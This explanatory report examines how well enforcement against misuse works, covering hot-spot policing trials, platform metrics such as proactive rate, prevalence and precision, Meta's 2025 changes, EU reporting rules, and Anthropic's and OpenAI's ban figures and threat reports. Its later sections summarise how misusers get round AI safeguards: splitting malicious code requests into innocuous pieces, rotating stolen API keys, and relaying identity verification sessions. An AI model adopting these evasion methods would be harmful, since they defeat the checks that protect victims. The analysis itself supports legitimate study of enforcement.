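Later trials put officers where crime was concentrated. In *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (1995), Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd selected 110 small clusters of addresses in Minneapolis with many calls to the police and randomly chose half for extra patrol. Those places got about twice as much police presence as the others. They had 6% to 13% fewer calls about crime, and observers saw disorderly behavior there about half as often.

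Anthony Braga and colleagues (2019) reviewed 78 tests of hot spots policing for the Campbell Collaboration and found notable reductions in crime in 62. Crime in the surrounding streets was more likely to fall than to rise. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any counterterrorism measure. But many of the tests combined patrols with other work, such as clearing derelict lots, so officers' visibility does not account for all of the reduction.

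A natural experiment in Buenos Aires isolated the effect of visible guards more cleanly. In July 1994 a bomb destroyed the city's main Jewish center and killed 85 people, and a week later the government put police guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Because the choice of sites had nothing to do with car theft, *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) could use car thefts to measure how guards affect ordinary crime. It compared 37 guarded blocks with 839 others in three neighborhoods. Car thefts on the guarded blocks fell by about 75% relative to the others, but there was no significant change one or two streets away.

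The guards had a large effect over a very short distance. Car thefts fell by about 0.08 a month on each guarded block, or three a month in all. The guards may have displaced these thefts to other blocks. If thieves had stolen those three cars on the other 839 blocks instead, thefts there would have risen by about 0.004 a month per block, far too little to notice.

Visible policing worked better where offenses were frequent, happened in a few known places, and were committed largely by opportunists who could see the guard. Among the AI cases, the images from Grok's public account on X come closest to these conditions, because many users made them on a whim and X could put a block at the point where they made them. A criminal group that runs phishing campaigns is more like the militant groups of the 1970s, which had a purpose and could choose another method.

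### Rare attacks, and the missing studies of AI

When attacks are very rare, even a well-designed study cannot detect an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in attacks at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 45 attacks before the measure and 23 in an equally long period afterward. American records include 124 hijackings in five years, so researchers could detect a halving there within a few years. If attacks happen once a decade, they would need about 450 years of records before the measure and as many after it.

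Even after ten years without an attack, the true rate could be as high as three a decade, so a record without attacks shows little. Lum and colleagues name secrecy and officials' reluctance to experiment as further obstacles to research. They note that police forces used to guard their crime data too, until working with researchers became normal.

Misuse of AI to make biological weapons is also too rare for outcome studies, so any evidence about safeguards against it has to come from tests. Fraud, harassment and malware are common enough to study, yet there may be no study of AI companies' enforcement comparable to the hot-spot trials. The nearest equivalent is probably the drop in Grok's public images after X's block, but that is a simple before-and-after comparison that started near the peak of a craze, so the number might have fallen anyway.

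A better study would be difficult for several reasons. Companies know whom they banned and when, but banks, police forces and victims know about the losses, and usually nobody can tell which model wrote a particular scam message. A company tends to apply a new filter to all its users at once, which leaves no comparison group, and it may release a new model in the same month. Users can also switch to other companies' models, so even a comparison between countries would miss the harm they then did with those models.

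Randomization would solve some of these problems. Leaving known scammers alone would be hard to defend, but a company that cannot introduce an identity check everywhere at once could choose by lottery which countries get it first. Researchers could then compare reported fraud in those countries with that in the rest. However, unless scammers used the company's model in a large share of all fraud, the check's effect would be too small to detect.

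## Platform transparency reports: removal counts and prevalence

Where nobody has studied outcomes, outsiders depend mostly on the figures that companies publish about their own enforcement. Social media platforms have published such figures for longer than AI companies have. YouTube and Facebook released their first regular enforcement reports in 2018, and researchers, auditors and regulators have since looked closely at what the figures measure.

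### Removal counts

The simplest figure is the number of items removed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a slightly wider total called "content actioned" that also includes posts it covers with a warning. According to Meta's *Content actioned* (2024), removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five items, one for the post and one for each photo, while removing the same post from Instagram counts as one. The total leaves out spam and fake accounts that Meta blocks as they are created, which would probably add millions a day.

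Like a ban total, a removal count rises when people break the rules more often. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Once Meta recognizes the link, it removes them all, and the count jumps even though Meta is no better at catching spam than before. Something similar may have happened with fake accounts in 2025. Meta (2026) reported under the EU's code on disinformation that it had acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts rose from about 4% to 5% of daily active people.

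### The proactive rate

The proactive rate measures how much of a company's enforcement began without a user's complaint:

proactive rate = items the company found and acted on before anyone reported them ÷ all items it acted on.

*Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% when the company first published it to more than 97% in 2021. The denominator includes only content the company acted on, so the figure does not mean that Facebook caught 97% of all hate speech.

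Suppose users publish 1,000 posts that break a rule. The company's software finds 40 of them, and the company also removes 2 that users reported. Its proactive rate is 40/42, or 95%, and its detection rate is 42/1,000, or 4.2%. The proactive rate can then move in the opposite direction from the detection rate:

| Situation | Posts removed | Proactive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 42 | 95% | 4.2% |
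| Software finds 10 more | 52 | 96% | 5.2% |
| Reporting gets harder, and the company acts on only 1 report | 41 | 98% | 4.1% |
| Reporting gets easier, and the company acts on 20 reports | 60 | 67% | 6.0% |

The company looks best when it has made complaining difficult. It looks worst when it catches the most.

Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) describes the rate as an indicator of how effectively Meta detects violations, but acknowledges that it may fall when user reporting improves and that it leaves out violations the company never found. Small changes in the definition also affect the rate. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that the company used to count a comment as user-reported if someone had reported the post above it. When Meta dropped this rule in 2023, the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation.

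Companies sometimes misdescribe the figure themselves. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* claimed that automated flagging detected 94% of all violating content on the site. But YouTube's enforcement report sorts *removed* videos by who flagged them first, so the 94% is almost certainly a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained, but these figures don't show how many scam advertisements stayed up.

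### The 2021 leak

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked internal documents in 2021 with estimates of the missing detection rate. Facebook's researchers thought the company could address only about 3% to 5% of hate speech, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. MyJoyOnline's *Facebook denies weak performance on hateful content*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, says one team estimated that automated systems removed only 1% of posts that broke the company's rules.

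According to the Journal, the posts that Facebook removed automatically accounted for 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. That figure excludes posts that human reviewers removed and posts that Facebook left up but showed to fewer people. Even so, it is close to the invented example, in which a company can truthfully publish a rate of 95% while missing almost everything.

Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, denied that the company had misrepresented its progress. He agreed that the proactive rate does not show what Facebook misses. He argued that the company set a high bar for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that described or condemned hatred, and that it limited the spread of posts it was unsure about instead. He wrote that critics should judge Facebook by prevalence, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to 0.05%.

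### Prevalence and the violative view rate

Platforms usually measure prevalence in views:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content.

A prevalence of 0.05% means that five of every 10,000 views are of something that breaks the rules. The company samples views and has reviewers label what people saw, so the figure includes violations that nobody reported and no software caught. Prevalence rises when people post more violations, those posts spread further, enforcement weakens, or the company widens its rules.

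Facebook's 0.05% prevalence figure and the leaked estimates can both be correct. Suppose 5,000 out of 10 million views are of hate speech, and automatic removal prevented another 200. Removal stopped about 4% of the hate speech views that would have occurred, and without it prevalence would have been 0.052%. Low prevalence can therefore mean that the company enforces its rules well, or that hate speech would be a tiny share of what people see even without enforcement.

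Rare violations are also hard to measure. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain about five violations, and the company would need about 770,000 views to estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value. Stratified sampling can reduce that number. Mistaken labels are a bigger problem. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 2,000 as a violation, a true prevalence of 0.05% will be measured as 0.10%. Meta has at least two people label each item and a third settle disagreements, but a small change in how strictly they read a rule can still change the result substantially.

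YouTube calls its version the violative view rate and excludes spam from it. Google's *Transparency Report* gives these ranges for the fourth quarter of each year:

| Year | Violative view rate |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| 2019 | 0.16–0.18% |
| 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| 2021 | 0.12–0.14% |
| 2022 | 0.09–0.11% |
| 2023 | 0.11–0.12% |
| 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

YouTube credits much of the early fall to machine learning. This is plausible because most of the drop came soon after it invested heavily in the technology in 2017. But the rate would also halve if harmless views doubled while violating views stayed the same. Outsiders cannot rule this out because YouTube declined to publish the total number of views that violating videos received, the NZ Herald reported. Rule changes can also raise the rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes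 a slight increase in 2025 after YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling.

### Appeals, reversals and precision

Wrongful removals also cause harm. Platforms publish how many decisions users appeal and how many items the company later restores, but restorations divided by removals should not be read as an error rate. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), Facebook acted on 17.4 million pieces of hate speech in the last quarter of 2021. Users appealed about 770,000 of those decisions, and Facebook restored 293,000 items, or 1.7% of those it had acted on.

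Restoration counts understate mistakes, because most people don't appeal and some appeals fail. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes a couple with nearly a million followers whose accounts Meta flagged for deletion over fraud. Meta rejected their appeal and told them they could not request another review. If Meta was wrong, its restoration figures would not show the mistake. Restorations also don't follow appeals closely, because Meta reverses mistakes that it finds itself. In the same quarter of 2021, Facebook users appealed about 21,600 spam decisions and Facebook restored 54.1 million items.

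Precision is a better measure, and Meta began publishing it in late 2025:

precision = items correctly acted on ÷ all items acted on.

Meta estimates precision by having reviewers recheck a sample of removed content (*Precision*, 2025), so the figure does not depend on whether anyone complained. But a company can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations, which lowers the detection rate. Precision is therefore informative only alongside a figure for the violations the company missed.

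### Meta's loosening of enforcement in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its automated searches on illegal and severe violations and rely more on users' reports for the rest. It also switched off systems that made too many mistakes and required more certainty before removing a post. Because Meta deliberately reduced enforcement at a known date, outsiders had a natural experiment on the effects of removals.

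Meta's removals fell, as expected. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. The proactive rate, appeals and restorations also fell in a range of policy areas, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

Mistakes fell too. Meta had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. It reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. The digital rights group SMEX pointed out that these figures partly reflect fewer removals. A company that makes 150,000 mistakes in a million removals would make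 75,000 in half a million with the same accuracy.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, avoids that problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. Roughly one removal in ten is still wrong, which is near the better end of the December 2024 estimate. Accuracy therefore seems to have improved much less than the 75% figure suggests, though that figure covers only the United States and the precision figures are global.

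Meta reported that prevalence stayed much the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
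| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

For the second quarter of 2025, Meta attributed a further increase to its changes alone. By then, prevalence had about tripled in a year and a half, and the company accepted that looser enforcement caused some of the increase. Outsiders cannot tell how much, because new training changed how reviewers labeled the sample, so the figures before and after it are not strictly comparable. Meta gave the same reason for an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram. In March 2026, it also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with its next reports, so the newest figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones either.

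Meta also rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. Those posts no longer count toward prevalence, however many people see them. Meta reported its early reduction in mistakes for the United States, but its prevalence figures are global. If Americans accounted for a tenth of all views, a 50% rise in violations there would take a global rate of 0.060% to 0.063%, and both round to 0.06%.

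Outside researchers got a very different result. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported on a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which attributed the increase in threats and hate speech to the looser rules and to people seeing more political content. Both findings could be correct, a point Tech Policy Press' *What are the politics of a platform* makes about a similar dispute over X, where outsiders could count hateful posts but only the company could measure how often people saw them.

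Prevalence stayed flat in most categories, which is some evidence that many of the removals Meta stopped making had prevented few views. This evidence would be stronger if Meta had published separate prevalence figures for the United States and for countries where enforcement changed less.

### Removals that come too late

Studies of timing suggest that removing fewer posts might make little difference to what people see, because many posts get most of their attention before they are removed. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) used daily records of public Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and treated a post as removed when it disappeared from the records. Posts got 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours, and the median removed post had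 been up for 21 hours.

The researchers then predicted how much engagement each removed post would have had if it had stayed up. Before the attack, removals prevented about 21% of the predicted engagement. On January 12, six days after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts. These 1,416 removals prevented less than 1%, though each would have added as much to a removal count as any other.

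Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, turned the method into a general metric:

prevented dissemination = 1 − (engagement before removal ÷ predicted engagement without removal).

An analysis of 2.6 million posts from the summer of 2023 found that removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025), the median post took three hours to reach half of its engagement. Edelson blamed the mismatch between a fast feed and slow moderation.

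Both studies probably understate the effect of enforcement, because their data left out posts that Facebook blocked before publication and often missed those it removed between two checks, the cases in which removal works best. The researchers also could not always tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post. Most of the removed posts in the later study were spam, so its findings may not apply to threats or hate speech.

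*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) fitted a curve to records that platforms submitted to the EU in 2024. The share of illegal posts still online after *t* days is modeled as e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average delay. The average delay was about 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. On that curve, 80% of the illegal posts that Facebook eventually removed were still up after a week. The platforms are hard to compare fairly, because more than 90% of YouTube's records concerned copyright and TikTok's concerned mostly other things.

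Truong and colleagues then simulated how posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts. An average removal delay of nine hours or less cut illegal content by 95% or more. An average delay of one day cut views by about 60%, and delays beyond 46 days had almost no effect. The 60% reduction is about three times what Goldstein and colleagues estimated from real posts at a similar delay, so the simulation may overstate the effect of one-day removals. It also assumes that illegal posts are exactly as appealing as legal ones.

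Platforms designed prevalence to answer this objection. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) argues that hate speech seen a million times in ten minutes is far worse than hate speech seen ten times in thirty minutes. Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air, and points out that it includes views of posts that were removed late or never detected. YouTube prefers the violative view rate to removal times for the same reason. Prevalence partly answers the objection, because a company that always removes posts too late will have a high prevalence despite its high removal count. But a low prevalence could be due to enforcement or to users posting little violating content. Prevented dissemination is meant to estimate the effect of enforcement.

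### Reports that the law requires

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish how many complaints they received. Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating Transparency?*, compared how Facebook and Twitter implemented these rules. Twitter included NetzDG complaints in its ordinary menu for reporting a post, while Facebook used a separate form that was harder to find. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported about 265,000 complaints, and Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 items.

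Facebook almost certainly did not have less than a hundredth as much illegal content. Its number was low because of a design choice, just as a harder reporting process raises the proactive rate in the example above. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million, saying its report gave a distorted picture.

The 24-hour deadline also started with the complaint, so it did not cover the time a post spent online before anyone complained. Platforms reported removing 80% of illegal content within 24 hours under the German and Austrian laws in 2022. This is compatible with the long delays that Truong and colleagues found if most of the delay comes before the complaint.

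The EU's Digital Services Act replaced the German rules, dropping the fixed deadline but requiring much more disclosure. Since September 2023, large platforms have had to submit a statement of reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this "revolutionary" because earlier reports gave only totals for six months or more. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analyzed 439 million statements that eight platforms had submitted in four months.

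The database records enforcement activity much better than its effect. Papaevangelou and Votta found that platforms filled it in inconsistently and that it contained no data on language. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, concluded that it falls short of its aims, including monitoring the spread of illegal content. Platforms classify more than 99% of the content as breaking their own terms, so they don't have to judge whether it was illegal. Truong and colleagues excluded X because of suspicious patterns in its data, which an earlier audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), had also found. They suggest adding the date of detection and the number of views, since without these nobody can tell whether a removal came in time to matter.

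The act also requires regular summary reports, but these were hard to compare because each company chose its own format. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found that most platforms published them as PDF documents or web pages, although the law calls for a machine-readable format. Standard templates apply to the reports due from early 2026, and Meta moved its voluntary reports from four a year to two to match the new timetable. The templates should make removals, response times, appeals and the error rates of automated systems comparable across platforms. But the act does not require platforms to publish prevalence, so the first harmonized reports still lack a denominator for the removal counts.

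### Who checks the figures

Meta has invited outsiders to review its metrics twice. In 2018 Facebook set up a group of academics led by Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale. The company paid the members, which Princeton SPIA (2019) described as standard for such boards. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019) summarized the group's findings for Facebook. The group judged the metrics reasonable and compared prevalence to the way governments measure crime. It also made 15 recommendations, including publishing the accuracy of enforcement and the prevalence of violations in particular regions. Facebook adopted some and called a few others infeasible.

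The accounting firm EY then audited the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated. The audit was a useful check because the company had made counting errors before. In 2019, for example, Facebook found that a logging fault had distorted its published removal figures for three quarters.

Neither review tested whether posts were labeled correctly. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), the academics' task did not include auditing the company's labeling. EY expressly gave no opinion on how Meta identified or labeled violations, and in effect checked that Meta had calculated the ratio correctly. Meta still defines violations, draws the sample and employs or directs the people who label it.

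Prevalence could become harder to check if AI labels the sample used to estimate it. In its report on the first half of 2026, Meta credited large language models with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in two quarters. If similar models also label the sample, they may miss the same posts that the filter misses, and reported prevalence would fall while people kept seeing those posts.

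## AI companies' own reports of bans and disrupted operations

Meta and YouTube estimate how much rule-breaking content people see. Anthropic instead publishes the number of accounts it bans, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on operations they have stopped.

### Four half-years of bans

Anthropic's figures go back to the second half of 2024 and include appeals and reversals. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

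| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The total fell by more than a third in early 2025, then doubled, then rose almost eightfold. Anthropic gave no reason for the jump when it published the latest figure. User growth may explain part of it.

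Anthropic also widened its stated grounds for a ban. For the first two periods, it named only its usage policy. For the second half of 2025, it added its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. But that half-year's total was only about twice the one before, and the same grounds applied in the first half of 2026. The wider grounds therefore can't explain the jump in 2026 unless Anthropic began enforcing those rules much more strictly that year. The complaints from people with Russian documents suggest that it might have, but a few complaints are weak evidence of the reasons for ten million bans.

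Appeals rose about as fast as bans, which suggests that many of the new bans hit people who wanted their accounts back. If the extra bans had fallen almost entirely on accounts that software had registered in bulk, appeals should have risen much less, because the owners of such accounts would seldom bother to appeal. The inference isn't secure, since spammers can automate appeals too.

Reversals rose 25-fold, much faster than either bans or appeals. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals are roughly a minimum for the number of wrongful bans. If the people who did not appeal had as good a case as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrongful. The true number is probably well below that, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, although reviewers may also have wrongly rejected some appeals.

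### Child safety reports and the European report

Anthropic's child safety reports to NCMEC have grown even faster than its bans, from 421 in the second half of 2024 to 613, then 5,005, then 15,079.

Two changes make the figures in this series hard to compare over time. Anthropic at first relied on hash matching, which compares uploaded images with known abuse material. In the second half of 2025 it added classifiers, which can recognize uncatalogued images. It also switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and one report may cover several pieces.

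Anthropic split its total for the first half of 2026 by how it found the cases. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 reports and the classifier for 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. These add up to 14,825, which is 254 fewer than the published total.

The split still shows that the classifier did not cause most of the increase, because hash matching alone produced more than twice as many reports as all methods together had in the previous half-year. Hash matching also works in much the same way from one period to the next, so a rise in matches is better evidence of more uploads of this material than a rise in bans is of more rule-breaking. However, a larger database of known images would also produce more matches.

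European law requires some further disclosure. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only for the features of the Claude.ai website and app that fall under the act. Most of the hackers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts used a different product, the programming tool Claude Code. The company wrote that the standard reporting templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. Some of the reported enforcement was blocking web addresses in results from Claude's search provider.

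### Threat reports as case series

Threat reports resemble what doctors call a case series, a description of several patients without a comparison group. They can establish that misuse happens and how, but not how often, or whether enforcement worked.

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking and fraud to biological misuse. The report cautions that these cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic has banned about 14.6 million accounts since July 2024, and the public knows the reason for only a tiny fraction of those bans.

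A company may also have its own reasons to publish a case. In June 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese operation that generated criticism of American data centers and tariffs. Some of its accounts also appeared to be spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI considered the case significant even though the operation did not appear to have shifted public opinion. The case may well have deserved publication, but OpenAI was not a neutral judge of that, because it needs data centers and a good reputation for privacy.

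The absence of a type of misuse from a company's report is also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's September report, the only case involving its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was one of distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. The company found no hacking with these models and pointed to safeguards that greatly limit what they will do for hackers. The safeguards may be the reason, but attackers may also have had less access to the models, or Anthropic may have failed to notice them. Anthropic's access controls did block one criminal group, which tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release.

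Refusals are an equally uncertain guide, because a model can refuse every forbidden request in a test and still help with a crime. OpenAI found in 2025 that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests from hackers, who then asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The company calls this the "gray zone", where the same request could come from a criminal or an ordinary programmer.

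OpenAI has come closest to reporting how common misuse is in the case of scams. It estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, and that people use it to spot or avoid scams millions of times a month. These figures imply that scammers use it at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate, and the comparison doesn't measure money lost, since one message from a scammer can cost a victim far more than one warning saves.

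### How far the operations reached

Both companies estimate the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 operations stay within one community on one platform. Category 2 operations use several platforms but don't catch on, Category 3 operations reach several communities, and Category 4 operations get into mainstream media. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now an investigator at OpenAI and helped write its October 2025 report.

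| Operation and origin | Published | What it did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News, Russia | OpenAI, October 2025 | Fake news sites and videos, mostly about Africa | 2 |
| Nine-emdash Line, China | OpenAI, October 2025 | Posts about the South China Sea and Philippine politics | 2 |
| Fish Food, Russia | OpenAI, February 2026 | Posts for the pro-Russian network Rybar | High 3 |
| No Bell, Russia | OpenAI, February 2026 | Articles on African news sites, many by an apparently invented academic | Low 4 |
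| Trolling Stone, several countries | OpenAI, February 2026 | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Low 4 |
| International Burke Institute, Russia | OpenAI, August 2026 | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Low 3 |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Russia | Anthropic, September 2026 | Daily radio content in the Central African Republic | 4 |
| LKM Company, France | Anthropic, September 2026 | About 70 fake news sites, apparently for paying clients | 2 |
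| Bogus Bylines, Iran | OpenAI, October 2026 | Almost 100 articles under seven false names, plus social media comments | Articles 4, comments 2 |
| Dark Clark, Russia | OpenAI, October 2026 | A front think tank and faked audio in Latin America | 5 |

These ratings measure how far an operation spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind, how much the AI contributed, or what the ban achieved. A high rating does not reflect well on the company, since the operation spread that far before the company stopped it.

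Dark Clark is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* gave it the first Category 5 rating in the company's reports. The operation faked a recording of a water company employee in Bolivia saying that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026) reports that the government had to deny it. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes. Staff in Latin America, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians, seem to have produced most of the original content for the operation's think tank. The ban by itself therefore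 mostly took away help with writing reports. OpenAI's publicity may have done more damage, because a front organization is of little use once people know who runs it.

Evidence of an operation's reach often comes from the people the company banned. Dark Clark's operators took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) relies on scammers' own inputs to describe the scale of a romance scam in Indonesia. The inputs suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

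Outside research can lead OpenAI to correct its ratings. OpenAI first put Stop News in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and independent researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to post on those sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2. The researchers could check this case because the operation's output was public, but they have no such way to check a case in which someone used a model to plan a fraud.

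The Fish Food case is rare evidence of how much the AI mattered. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them posted by six different accounts on X. The most popular got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 on an account with 827. The same model wrote all six at the same moment, so the difference in reach almost certainly came from the accounts and not from the AI. Banning the ChatGPT user removed a source of text that the operators could replace, and any action against the accounts on X was up to X.

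### What happened after a ban or a refusal

Some operations come back. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that STORM-2035 had returned, as Stop News had. OpenAI also linked an influence operation that Anthropic banned in 2025 to the actor behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The companies can't calculate a return rate from cases like these because they know only about the returning users they recognize.

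Bans on one service can also leave the rest of an operation running. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind Nine-emdash Line, a Philippine news site independently found part of the network still posting on X.

Images were a large part of the original Stop News campaign, but VIGINUM found that its use of AI-generated images fell drastically after reports by Meta and OpenAI. This is some of the best evidence that exposure affects an operation. However, the operators moved to short videos, which did poorly. In August 2025 the operation's main Africa account on X had 172 followers. There is no sign that the ban caused this, and the campaign may never have had much of an audience.

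In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. According to OpenAI, the model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with nearly the same structure, so the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

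The operation did badly anyway. Most of the posts that OpenAI found had no engagement, and no video on the operation's YouTube channel had more than four views. The user reported that the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The refusal may have made the plan worse, but the platforms' removals and the weak material are at least as likely to explain the failure.

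OpenAI learned all this because the account stayed open after the refusal. If the company had banned the user in mid-October, it would have recorded one successful refusal and one ban, and would never have seen the status report. Watching a suspect for longer can show a company whether its measures work, but it also lets the suspect keep using the model.

The user also described teams that ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but anyone can download such open-weight models, and no company can then ban the person using them. In other cases people combined services. The operator behind No Bell asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and a group that wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. These cases are evidence that displacement happens, but the companies can't measure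 it because each sees only the activity on its own services.

### Stolen keys and the time to a ban

Threat reports seldom give both the date misuse began and the date of the ban, so outsiders can't calculate a typical delay as researchers did for Facebook's removals. In a few cases, they can at least set limits on the delay. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, registered the web addresses for its fake news sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations stopped from December onward, so the sites probably ran for several months. Anthropic describes this as early disruption because the network had not yet built a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

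Hackers need much less time. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban a day later would be too late for that victim, though it may protect later ones. In another attack, the same criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours.

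The same criminals stole their victims' API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model and bill that company. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A French-speaking political hacker used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign. The hacker's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' own.

Stolen keys weaken several measures. Identity checks fail because the account belongs to a real, verified customer, and a ban cuts off the victim while the attacker moves to the next key. Another group, which attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, had software that opened accounts in bulk on exchanges and marketplaces and got past their automated identity checks. The group also lured people to fake verification pages, forwarded their documents to the genuine check and kept the verified session. It targeted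 other companies' checks, but the method could work on any check that ends with a verified session in a web browser.

### Judging uplift from cases

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much AI helps criminals. In October 2025, OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. The models did help them work more efficiently, with fewer language errors in phishing emails and quicker fixes to code. Eleven months later, Anthropic wrote that individuals were running campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

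Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The political hacker, for example, targeted 42 organizations in Europe, most of them connected with politics, and broke into at least 14. The hacker used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. The hacker also built a search engine for looking up people connected to a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records.

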